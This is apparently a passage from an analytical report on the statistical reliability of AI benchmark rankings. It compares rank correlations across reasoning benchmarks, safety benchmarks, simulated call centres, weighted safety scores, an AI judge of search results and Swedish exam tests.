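Qian and colleagues compared five benchmarks in each of three fields. A benchmark's average tau with the other four ranges from 0.52 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 0.79 for two tests of science and graduate-level knowledge. An average of 0.52 means that about a quarter of the pairs are in opposite orders. AIME has only 30 problems, so sampling error could account for much of this disagreement. Sampling error is a less likely explanation for MMLU-Pro's average of 0.65, because that test is far larger. The benchmarks it was compared with include tests of emotional intelligence and of following instructions, which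 may measure different abilities.

They also built shorter benchmarks by keeping 35% of the questions. Over 14 models, the average tau between the short and full versions was 0.93. But when they repeatedly drew samples for the short version and ranked the models on each, the average tau between those rankings was only 0.69. Most of the difference probably arises because the short version is part of the full one, so the same answers count in both rankings. The 0.69 figure is the better guide to how far to trust a ranking from the short version.

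In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of a benchmark's questions from the effect of how it marks the answers. They had 13 openly available models answer the questions from five safety benchmarks, then marked every answer with all five benchmarks' methods. Each model answered each question only once, so any difference between markings of the same question comes from the marking method. Changing the marking method moved a model's rate of unsafe answers more than changing the questions did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points. However, this was true of only 8 of the 13 models, and they call the result suggestive.

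They then ranked the models under every combination except those using one marking method, which labelled nearly every answer unsafe. The models at the top and bottom hardly moved. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. In the middle, a model adapted for finance ranged over nine places. Average agreement between such rankings would look fairly high because the extreme models, like the weak search systems, supply many pairs that are easy to order. Those pairs would be little help to a buyer comparing two models in the middle.

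Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models separately for each of ten categories and compared the benchmarks using Spearman's correlation. Two benchmarks typically correlate at about 0.85 for fraud and for adult content, but at only 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, rankings for privacy correlate with rankings for other harms at 0.69. A model's place in a privacy ranking thus depends more on the benchmark than on how the model handles privacy.

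They count a category as sound if different benchmarks rank models on it more similarly than a single benchmark ranks them across categories. Four of the ten categories pass, but three of those pass by less than 0.01. With 13 models, one adjacent swap in otherwise identical rankings lowers Spearman's correlation by 0.005, so those three margins amount to about one swap. Privacy fails by much more than that.

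### A close match between uncertain scores

In Siddiqui and Perera's study, which used simulated call centres, two rankings of twelve models put 59 of the 66 pairs in the same order, a tau of 0.79. But when they tested whether the models' scores on the real changes differed at all, the p-value was 0.07. It seems odd that a ranking could closely match scores that may not differ.

The test for differences covers every way in which twelve models might differ, so it has less power to detect any one pattern. The test of the match checks only for differences in the order that the simulation predicts. If the real scores had been pure noise, a ranking from another source would rarely have matched them so well, so the p-value of 0.0002 for the match is evidence that the models differ. Most of that evidence probably comes from the broad division between the five models that lead both rankings and the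 three that trail in both, so it doesn't show that any given pair of neighbouring models is in the right order.

The match also depends on a few cases. Excluding the two changes from a US bank, out of 33 in total, lowers Spearman's correlation from 0.92 to 0.73.

The simulation might predict the models' order on the real changes only because strong models do well at everything. To check this, Siddiqui and Perera tested how well two general rankings predict the same order. Ranking the models by price orders 67% of pairs correctly, equivalent to a tau of about 0.33, and Arena's public leaderboard orders 60% of 55 pairs correctly, a tau of about 0.2. The simulation's 89% is far better than either, so it seems to measure something more specific than general strength. Part of that may be how well a model estimates its own uncertainty, because both scores reward forecast ranges of the right width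 and the models' success at this was similar in the two settings.

### Three short lists re-analysed

We can use the safety scores that Deniz and colleagues publish to see what a study of five models would have found. The top five models under equal weights are, in order, GPT-5 (A), Gemini 3 (B), Gemma4-31B (C), Claude-4.5 (D) and Gemma4-26B (E). The names GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude-4.5 refer here to the smaller versions GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table compares the equally weighted order with the order under each other set of weights. The chance level of extrapolated RBO is 0.82.

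| Priorities | Order of the five | Tau, five models | Exact two-sided p-value | Extrapolated RBO, p = 0.9 | Tau, all 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | D A B C E | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Coding assistance | A D B C E | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Customer service | B A C E D | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Content moderation | A D B C E | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Research | B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

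None of the five comparisons is significant in a two-sided test, and the healthcare ranking's RBO is almost at chance level. But the rankings are related, since each is based on a weighted average of the same nine scores.

The last row is the most misleading. The research weights seem to change the ranking least when only the five models are compared, with a single swap, but they change it most when all 15 are included. GPT-4o rises from seventh under equal weights to first under the research weights, and a study limited to the original five would have missed the new winner.

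The healthcare tau of 0.4 is also fragile, because Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5 both score 80.0 under equal weights and swapping them would raise it to 0.6.

Deniz and colleagues conclude that the best model depends on what the user needs. For these scores and weights, that follows from arithmetic and needs no p-value. Some of the leads are more likely than others to hold up on a new set of test questions. GPT-4o leads the research ranking by 2.1 points, partly because it scores 91.1 on privacy, compared with 69.4 for GPT-5. Claude-4.5 leads the healthcare ranking by only 0.4 points, which a few different questions could reverse.

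Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every search system used Umbrela to reorder its results before Umbrela judged them. Tau between the human and AI rankings fell to 0.63 for the top 60 systems, 0.44 for the top 20, 0.38 for the top 10 and −0.40 for the top five. They present the negative value as the end point of the decline.

With five systems, a tau of −0.40 has an exact two-sided p-value of 0.48, and even the top ten's 0.38 has one of about 0.16. Human scores for the leading systems were also very close after the reordering. The human judges gave all twelve systems that Umbrela scored above 0.95 out of 1 between 0.68 and 0.72. The −0.40 is therefore no evidence that Umbrela ranks the best systems backwards.

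Even without the five systems, the evidence supports their broader conclusion that a judge gives inflated scores and a less reliable order when it also helps to produce the results it marks. Among the top 60, the share of discordant pairs rises from 8% to 18%, or from about 140 pairs to about 325, and the gap between Umbrela's scores and the human ones is too large to miss.

The third case is the five leaders on the Swedish exams. Tau among them is at most 0.2, so the one-sided p-value is at least 0.41. Extrapolated RBO with p = 0.9 is at most 0.88, even if both tests have the same winner. Over the full list of 29 models, only about 5% of the pairs are discordant, so translated MMLU is useful for ranking models in Swedish, though the figures for the top five alone would suggest otherwise. But a buyer who has already narrowed the choice to those five can't count on the translated test to choose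 among them.
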